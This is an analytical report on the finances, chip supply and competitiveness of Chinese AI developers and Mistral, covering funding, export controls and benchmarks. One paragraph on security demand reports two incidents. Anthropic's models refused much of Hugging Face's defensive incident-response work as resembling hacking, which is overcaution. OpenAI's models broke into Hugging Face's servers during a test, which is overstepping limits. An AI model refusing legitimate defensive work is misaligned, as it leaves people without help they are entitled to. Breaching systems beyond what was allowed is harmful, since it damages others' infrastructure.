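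The government set up the fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $9 billion, mostly from a state chip fund and a Shanghai state investor. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November, and it has to cover a whole industry. State-owned companies have also invested in the developers. China Mobile, a telephone company, joined a Moonshot round in May that raised more than $2 billion, and an investment company owned by the city of Hefei joined DeepSeek's second round.

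Liang can keep spending on research and giving models away because no shareholders can demand sales. That freedom may have helped DeepSeek produce good research with few people, but it also removes pressure that might raise revenue. Liang's control does not seem to have lowered the company's valuation much. The second round valued DeepSeek at 500 billion yuan before new money, at least 25% above the June figure. JRJ's *DeepSeek Hires CITIC Securities to Prepare an IPO* (2026, in Chinese) described the round as close to completion in early September.

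The harder limit is how much DeepSeek can raise on these terms. The two rounds add up to about $15 billion. To raise another $50 billion at its September valuation, DeepSeek would have to sell 38% of the enlarged company. Liang could do that without losing control if the new shares had no votes, but he would need many more buyers willing to wait five years without a say. Tencent and CATL had reasons beyond the return on their shares to accept such terms, which a pension fund would not have. Tencent, for example, uses DeepSeek's models in its own products.

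DeepSeek also needs shares that its staff can eventually sell. ByteDance, Xiaomi and others have hired away some of its researchers, and in September it announced plans to add 150 people to a staff of about 300. A listing would help it compete with employers whose shares already have a market price.

### Shanghai or Hong Kong

DeepSeek has chosen to list its shares in mainland China. In July it aimed to apply around the turn of the year and list in 2027, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Reportedly Prepares an IPO* (in Chinese). By September the bank CITIC Securities was examining its business ahead of an offering on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. In 2025 that board opened to unprofitable AI companies.

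The main attraction of listing in Shanghai is the high valuation. Mainland savers have few other ways to invest in AI, and they have paid very high prices for the companies they can buy. Moore Threads, a Beijing chip designer, ended its first day on the STAR Market in December 2025 at more than five times its offer price. A rise of that size from the September valuation would take DeepSeek to about $430 billion.

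Such a price would be fragile. Most of DeepSeek's shares could not trade at first, because Liang holds the largest stake and the company's commercial investors can't sell until 2031. A small number of traded shares would then set the price for the whole company, as happened with PetroChina in 2007. Shanghai-listed companies also need regulators' approval for each large sale of new shares, which can take months, and money raised in yuan is harder to spend abroad.

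Hong Kong shares are usually cheaper than mainland ones, but foreign funds can buy them freely, and a listed company can sell new shares overnight, as Alibaba and MiniMax did in 2026. Since January 2025, American rules have barred American investors from buying private stakes in Chinese companies that train the largest models, but listed shares are exempt. A Hong Kong listing therefore gives Moonshot access to investors who could not join its private rounds.

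Moonshot would remain within the Chinese government's reach after listing in Hong Kong. Before filing, the company had to dismantle the overseas holding company through which it had raised money, after regulators introduced new rules, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Foreign shareholders may benefit, since shares in a mainland company should give them a direct claim on the business, whereas ByteDance's investors rely on contracts. But it would now be much harder for a founder to move the company abroad.

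DeepSeek can accept Shanghai's restrictions because its founder and other mainland investors have already supplied $15 billion. Moonshot has raised less and hopes to sell more abroad, so Hong Kong suits it better.

### Three months behind in capability

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. He used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both estimates can be right, because a model can be close to the leaders on general tests and further behind on one difficult skill. Neither estimate covers the stronger models that American laboratories use internally before release.

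Other evidence points to a gap of months. MiniMax reported that M4 ranked first among Chinese open models on 27 of 30 measures, but Caixin noted that it still trailed the best foreign closed models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rated the G7 group dominant in chips, cloud infrastructure and digital services.

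The lag in revenue is much longer. Moonshot reached $1 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, some 20 months after Anthropic reached about that level at the start of 2025. Investors now value Moonshot about as highly as they valued Anthropic at a similar size, which was $61.5 billion in March 2025. The gap in value therefore follows the gap in sales, which leaves the question of why a three-month lag in capability leads to such a large gap in revenue.

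The answer depends largely on how customers divide their work between models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an investor who expects open models to handle 95% of companies' requests eventually, leaving 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. Those remaining requests are the expensive ones. If every request used the same number of tokens and the leading models cost ten times as much, their 5% of requests would account for about a third of all spending. At 50 times the price, the largest difference mentioned in the article, they would account for almost three-quarters.

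A developer that is three months behind also faces more competition. By the time it matches a leading model, several others may have too, and at least one of them is likely to offer its weights for free. The leader, which had no rivals at that level for a few months, could charge more and sign long contracts. At the pace Anthropic grew in early 2026, even a three-month lead was worth billions of dollars.

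Chinese developers often can't serve all the customers they attract. Demand for Kimi K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity within weeks of the model's release, and in December MiniMax had to reassure investors that it was fully using its available chips. Anthropic, by contrast, could turn to several cloud companies for more computing capacity.

To be worth a trillion dollars at Anthropic's IPO multiple, Moonshot would have to increase its revenue more than fiftyfold and DeepSeek about a hundredfold. Anthropic's revenue grew almost fiftyfold in roughly 17 months, from about $1 billion to $47 billion, but it charged high prices for closed models and could buy the compute to run them.

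## American export controls and China's supply of AI chips

The American government limits the chips that Chinese companies can buy, which is one reason Chinese developers struggle to serve the customers they attract. Its rules have covered advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022, and it later added the memory used in those chips. The rules apply to TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers as well as American companies. China's government has responded with its own restrictions, some of which keep American chips out of China.

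### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. The table lists the main steps. Much of the early history comes from *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the January 2025 rule, and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* covers the changes later that year.

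| Date | American rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on selling China AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better, and many advanced chipmaking machines | Nvidia designed slower chips for China, the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Lower limits, which covered the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling China high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Chinese companies lived off stockpiles |
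| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips and of closed models' weights | The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of the H20 | The administration reversed the halt in July, but China blocked imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Few of the chips reached China |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent out large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Existing data centres got 90 days to obtain a licence |

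A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) ended the presumption that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse any application to sell H200-class chips to China. An exporter must show that American customers have enough supply and that its sales of a chip to China will not exceed half of its American sales of that chip. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's current Blackwell and Rubin generations, remain off limits.

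The November rule took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting round the existing limits by computing remotely in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent, and formally removes most of the January 2025 rule.

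China retaliated mainly with its control of raw materials. In August 2023 it began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024 it stopped selling them to American buyers, a day after the United States announced its ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, then suspended them within weeks as part of a truce. These measures gave China bargaining power but did not increase its supply of chips.

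China's limits on imports affected its own companies more. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 in 2025 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, since Chinese companies needed every chip they could get. That explanation fits 2026 less well, because the United States then offered a much better chip, the H200, and China still admitted few. In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under Chinese licences. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Keeping them in Hong Kong would satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but American export rules count it as part of China.

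### Chips, memory and machines

The most direct controls cover finished processors. They stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best products to Chinese companies and stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers such as Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company that leads China's AI chip industry. These controls take effect immediately, but a licence can reverse them just as quickly. Some chips still get through. McGuire reports that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly three million dies, or single pieces of silicon, for Huawei's Ascend processors despite the rules. An AI processor usually contains one or two dies for calculation.

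Controls on chipmaking machines have slower but longer-lasting effects than controls on chips. China can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so its leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes advanced chips with older machines. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

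Memory limits how many finished processors China can assemble. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them, but most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Chinese memory maker CXMT has only begun to produce it. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming a supplier.

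Licensing H200 sales to China gives ByteDance or Tencent more compute without giving Huawei any memory for its own chips. The H200 includes a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Nvidia's suppliers still may not sell to China separately.

### How many chips China makes

Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The first two rows below come from McGuire. The last comes from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, and covers all Chinese chipmakers. Its 2025 figure is derived from DIGITIMES's forecast of 136% growth.

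| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | none | Official statement in June 2025, with no method given |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000 to 300,000 | none | Huawei's supply of dies, reduced to match the available memory |
| McGuire | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) | Top of the public estimates, doubled for the high case, with growth assumed for 2026 |
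| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Number of chips that each source of memory could support |
| DIGITIMES | about 900,000 | 2.1 million | Shipments of high-end data-centre chips by all Chinese makers |

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because some count dies and others count chips. Huawei's main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies, so the 1.5 million dies that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make would yield at most 750,000 chips. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 ban, so an estimate that understated this stockpile would also have understated Huawei's output.

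Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is the most useful because it shows where the memory comes from. It starts with Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that China can make. It then adds 430,000 older chips built from the stockpile and from HBM smuggled in 2025, 240,000 newer chips with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The total of 1.5 million matches the number the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship. Only 16% of the chips depend on Chinese HBM, and Downing's finding suggests that even that share may be too high.

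Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei could then use only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. Analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's, which ignores memory and software. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit.

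### Huawei against Nvidia

Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips and Nvidia's at 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% under the most generous assumptions. McGuire reached a similar result earlier with simpler assumptions. Even his high case puts the computing power of Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

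Comparisons of single chips are less consistent. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at half the speed of an H100, while Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the newer H200. The estimates probably differ because the 950 can run at double speed when it calculates with very low-precision numbers, which the older Nvidia chips can't do, and analysts choose different speeds to compare. Real performance may be lower than either estimate. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after it failed to complete a training run on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

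Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 processors, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, but draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable systems. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can answer users' questions.

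The size of China's AI data centres remains a weakness. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

### How many chips China buys

The H200 licences had little effect on China's supply of AI chips in the first half of 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

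Approvals then far exceeded sales. The United States approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), published on 20 November. Three days earlier, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of chips under the licences and had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At a typical H200 price of $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved.

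The other nine-tenths, about 900,000 H200s, would have roughly equaled the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output on Epoch AI's estimate, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. McGuire had warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were about 3% of that 3 million.

### Computing power abroad

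Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent but not own American chips in data centres outside China. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many they use. ChinaTalk argued that even the American government can't know the number unless it requires data centres to identify their customers.

The November rule introduces a form of that requirement. A data centre needs a licence if it gives companies with Chinese parents more computing power than roughly 760 H200s provide. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between sites. The threshold is less than 1% of the 100,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent were each reportedly allowed, so the rule covers almost any serious use. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster called some of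 the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, and lawsuits may follow.

In November, Alibaba warned investors that changes to countries' rules on computing power might shrink its building plans, probably referring in part to this rule.

### Do the controls hold Chinese companies back or protect them?

McGuire argues that the controls work. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so computing power is the one clear American advantage. Huawei can't close the gap because it lacks good machines and enough memory. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint.

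He supported his case with a forecast that Chinese cloud companies' capital expenditure would stay largely flat to 2027 because they could not buy enough chips. That forecast now looks wrong, as Tencent's capital expenditure has since risen more than sixfold in a year. Chinese companies are therefore finding something to buy, although they get less computing power per dollar than Amazon does.

The opposing view is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a market that Nvidia would otherwise have kept. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites figures from the research firm Bernstein in which Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market falls from 39% in 2024 to a projected 8% in 2026, while Huawei's is expected to reach about 50%. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in sales in China. Huawei has also brought forward the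 training version of its next chip by three quarters, though it admits that it can't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

Chipmakers get feedback as well as revenue from their customers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's software improved because leading laboratories kept finding faults in it, and Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei. If they do, the export controls will have sped up the rise of a competitor that Nvidia's Chinese customers previously had little reason to help.

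American policy only partly explains Huawei's protected position. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also links the shift toward domestic chips to the Chinese government's push for self-reliance. Tom's Hardware reports that the government is pressing for domestic suppliers to meet as much as 80% of demand. The United States has been willing to license the H200 since January 2026, so much of Huawei's protection now comes from China's own restrictions.

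Both accounts can be true, because a shortage of good chips hurts ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek but brings customers to Huawei. The disagreement is about which effect will be larger in the long run.

- **Huawei's output in 2027.** Once the foreign stockpile has gone, a sharp fall would show that the controls still bind. Continued growth with Chinese HBM would show that Huawei has replaced what it lost.
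- **Buyers' choices.** Chinese developers still buy Nvidia chips when they can, according to Epoch AI. If they chose Ascend while H200s were freely available, Huawei would no longer need protection. China's import licences currently prevent that test.
- **Sales abroad.** A chipmaker that wins customers outside China has a competitive product. Huawei can't yet supply its home market, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could break American rules.

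The evidence so far favours McGuire on the next few years. Chinese developers are turning away work for lack of compute, and Huawei admits it is short of chips. This evidence is a weaker guide to the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but up to 20 times Huawei's output today.

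### Could a Chinese chipmaker reach a trillion dollars?

Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. The article also gives a projection of $67 billion for China's whole AI chip market in 2030.

That market would be too small to support a trillion-dollar chipmaker. At Nvidia's June multiple, a trillion-dollar valuation requires about $31 billion of annual profit. A chipmaker that kept 55% of its revenue as profit, as Nvidia roughly does, would need $57 billion of sales, or 85% of the projected market, but DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take only a little over half. Huawei's margins are also likely to be lower than Nvidia's, because its older process yields fewer working chips from each wafer. At a 25% margin, even the whole market would support a valuation of only about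 $540 billion.

The projection may be too low, however. At their third-quarter pace, Tencent and Alibaba alone would spend nearly $80 billion a year on capital expenditure, much of it for computing equipment. If the market reached $140 billion, a company with Nvidia's margins could be worth a trillion dollars with about 40% of it. Huawei's obstacle would then be supply, which the controls on machines and memory restrict.

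Huawei is also unlisted and owned by its employees, so it has no market value. Cambricon, its closest listed rival in AI chips, was worth around $80 billion at the end of 2025 and would have to grow more than twelvefold to reach a trillion. CXMT might have a better chance in a long memory shortage, since SK hynix passed a trillion dollars on memory alone. But SK hynix leads the market in HBM, which CXMT can barely make.

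### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also save compute by training on the outputs of stronger models, a technique called distillation. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but said these campaigns broke the American companies' terms of use and were the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

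China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded the next day, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reported that the Commerce Ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also use. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. American developers do build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) described in July. But the parallel is weak because Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors.

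In November Reuters reported that officials had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. The Reuters article published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), says that Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that the government encourages distillation in general but does not tell companies to distil American models.

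Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. One test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind as American companies close off access. Moonshot's best model was only about three months behind on 3 December, but it is unclear how much access had closed by then.

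A developer that succeeds at distillation still needs chips to run its model for every customer. The accusation could also lead to American sanctions, which could end Moonshot's talks with American cloud companies and cut Chinese developers off from their best-paying market.

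## Mistral and Europe's supply of computing power

European developers can buy the Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China, but they have far less money to spend on them and few data centres to put them in. Mistral is Europe's most valuable independent developer of general models. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded it in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. In September 2026 investors valued it at just over €21 billion ($24 billion), so its valuation would have to grow about 42-fold to reach $1 trillion.

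### Five rounds in three years

| Date | Money raised | Valuation after the round | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | about €240 million | Lightspeed (United States) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | about €1.9 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (United States) |
| June 2024 | €600 million, partly debt | about €5.8 billion | General Catalyst (United States) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
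| September 2026 | €3 billion | more than €21 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) |

American venture capital firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and chip companies led the last two. According to Sacra's *Mistral*, ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 and became the largest shareholder, with about 11%.

Samsung co-led Mistral's 2026 funding round with PSG Equity, an American firm that already owned shares, and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up the fund with about €5 billion so that Europe's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). A shortage of late-stage money in Europe has pushed many of its companies into foreign ownership or onto foreign stock exchanges. Luxembourg's government and the American fund manager BlackRock also joined the round, according to Mistral's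 *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

Mistral plans to spend the money on research, training capacity, data centres and sales abroad. Mensch told CNBC that the company aimed to train "bigger and faster models" (Kobie, 2026, *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*).

Mistral's five funding rounds total about €5.8 billion, or $6.6 billion. Anthropic had raised about 21 times as much before its listing, and DeepSeek raised more than twice as much in 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute contracts for the year to September 2027 cost an average of $5.8 billion a month, so Mistral's €3 billion would pay for about 18 days of that computing power.

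### Revenue and the multiple

Mistral last reported its revenue in February 2026. Annualised revenue was then above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Decoder. Dividing $24 billion by $400 million gives a multiple of 60, but that is too high because the revenue figure was seven months old when the round closed.

Mistral aimed to reach $1 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. If its revenue grew steadily towards that target, it had reached about $700 million by August, and Mistral was valued at about 33 times its annualised revenue. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* gives almost the same multiple, 34, for January. On this assumption, Mistral's value roughly doubled in a year because its revenue did.

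Growth may not have been steady. Maddyness reported that Mistral already had €300 million (about $350 million) of recurring revenue in September 2025, so most of the twentyfold rise happened before that month, and revenue grew only about 15% in the four months after it. At that pace, August's figure would have been about $500 million and the multiple about 47. The September number may have included signed contracts that customers had not started paying for, which would make the slowdown look worse than it was.

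In May 2026 Mistral set a target of €1 billion in revenue for the year, according to VentureBeat. This probably means annualised revenue. Actual sales of €1 billion from January to December would be a far harder target than February's, because Mistral would need to average about $97 million a month after starting the year at about $33 million.

### Open weights, private installation and data centres

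Mistral started by releasing its models with open weights. Outside developers tested, adapted and spread the first, Mistral 7B, released in 2023, at no cost to the company. In March 2025 Mensch was still presenting open models as the way to beat richer competitors (Goldman, 2025, *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*). By then, however, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were cheaper and better than Mistral's open models. According to Sacra, that was when Mistral stopped relying on having the best open model and concentrated on selling to large companies.

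Those companies mostly buy private installations. A bank, for example, runs the model on its own servers, so its clients' documents stay inside the bank. Mistral charges for the licence, software that adapts the model to the bank's data, and engineers who make it work. It also sells subscriptions to its chat assistant. Its customers include HSBC, BNP Paribas, Airbus, TotalEnergies and the shipping company CMA CGM.

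Running the newest model privately is expensive. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) pointed out that this design reduces computation but not memory, because all the parameters must stay loaded. At one byte each, they fill about a terabyte, which takes at least four Nvidia B300 chips. Four cost about $160,000 at the price Epoch AI assumes. HSBC can easily afford that, but many smaller firms would rather rent.

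Mistral's data centres are for customers who want to rent computing power from a European company. They also let Mistral train its models without renting from Amazon or Google. Mensch argues that a company selling AI to businesses needs to own everything from the chips to the finished product. Mistral is putting €1.2 billion into data centres in Sweden, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million. But data centres need a lot of capital, and Mistral has $400 million of revenue and must pay its lenders even if customers are slow to arrive. FrenchWeb thought the hard part would be getting Mistral's three businesses to help each other without taking on the burdens of all three.

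### How large is the demand for sovereign AI?

Mistral sells what it calls sovereign AI, meaning that customers control their data, the models, the computing power and the finished systems. The case for paying for this control was hypothetical until June 2026, when Anthropic had to cut customers off from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks to comply with an American export-control order. No one can withdraw a model once a customer has downloaded its weights. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care now ask most often for "business continuity" (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

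European customers also have a legal reason to choose a European supplier. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold, even on servers in Europe. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee it would never hand over French data. Mistral offers a version of Large 4 that it runs entirely itself, under European law.

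Security work has created another source of demand for open-weight models. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's engineers tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The engineers switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so Mistral earned nothing from the work.

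Spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure, meaning computing services that keep data under local control, is still modest. The research firm Gartner forecast in early 2026 that it would total $80 billion worldwide that year, including about $47 billion in China and $13 billion in Europe, and that Europe's share would rise to about $23 billion in 2027. At Anthropic's IPO valuation of 19 times sales, a company needs about $53 billion of sales to be worth a trillion dollars. Even if Mistral won all of Europe's 2026 spending, it would have only about a quarter of those sales, and most of the spending goes on servers and storage, not models.

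Mistral had just over 100 large clients in February, which paid at most about $4 million a year each on average. At that rate, it would need more than 13,000 of them to reach $53 billion a year, and by September it had more than 125.

Mistral is also looking for customers outside Europe. It operates in 20 countries and has announced a partnership with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. The American defence contractor Booz Allen tested Large 4 on its own security benchmark and praised its cost. Governments in the Gulf or Asia may well prefer a French supplier to an American or Chinese one, since France is less likely to cut off their access for strategic reasons.

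But a French supplier is still foreign in Riyadh or Delhi. A government that wants full control can download the weights of Large 4, or of a stronger Chinese model, and hire its own engineers. Within Europe, Amazon opened a separate "sovereign" cloud in Germany in January 2026, and the Canadian developer Cohere became a direct competitor by merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Sovereign demand protects Mistral's place in a few industries where customers will accept a weaker model, but that protected market is not yet large enough for a trillion-dollar company.

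### Large 4 against the leading models

The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index. It launched the current version, which is harder than the last, on 27 October. The scores below come from that launch and from its later pages on individual models, including *Mistral* and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Small revisions since October may have changed some of them.

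| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | closed | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | closed | 55 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | open | 26 |

Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 is the best model from outside the United States and China. It scores below Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model in Anthropic's current range.

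Large 4 is not especially cheap to use either. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, according to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, while Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A model loses some of that advantage if it needs more tokens to finish a task, so Artificial Analysis also measures cost per task. Large 4 costs $2.06 per task and Fable 5.2 costs $26.54, but GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 in October and scored more than twice as high as Large 4. A customer with no special need for control has little reason to choose Mistral.

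Mistral's own results are better because they focus on coding. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mistral reported 41% for Large 4 and 40% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open model. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. In blind comparisons, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of cases and to Claude Opus 5.5's in 22%. Stock also called Large 4 the best open model for cybersecurity, but in Mistral's published chart it scored 51%, while two Chinese open models scored 56% and 57%.

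The lead in open coding models did not last long. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 67% on Terminal-Bench in Artificial Analysis' October tests, before its weights were public, and anyone could download them by 3 December.

In October Mensch said that Mistral was "only a few months" from catching the American leaders, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Mistral's rapid improvement supports his claim. Its previous large release, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the same index, compared with 26 for Large 4. The evidence against him is that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 20 points more than Large 4, yet was itself about three months behind the best closed models in December. Three more weeks of training after the October preview halved Large 4's cost per task but raised its index score by only one point.

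Computing power is the most likely explanation for much of the gap. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, using about 10 megawatts of power. That many chips would cost about $150 million at Epoch AI's assumed price. Anthropic spent more than 30 times as much in one quarter on computing power rented at short notice. Reaching even 26 with so little equipment is good evidence that Mistral's researchers are skilled, and it suggests that more chips would help.

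### What Europe has built and what it has announced

According to a Federal Reserve comparison, the European Union had about 5% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, and the United States had about 74%. Europe's planned data-centre capacity is much larger than its existing capacity.

| Project | Size | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia chips | running since September 2025 |
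| Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich | about 10,000 Nvidia chips | running since early 2026 |
| Mistral's French cluster | 3,800 Nvidia chips used for Large 4 | running |
| Mistral's Swedish data centres | €1.2 billion | announced in February 2026, due from 2027 |
| Campus near Paris, backed by Mistral, Nvidia, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the French state bank Bpifrance | 1,400 megawatts | announced in May 2025, due from 2028 |
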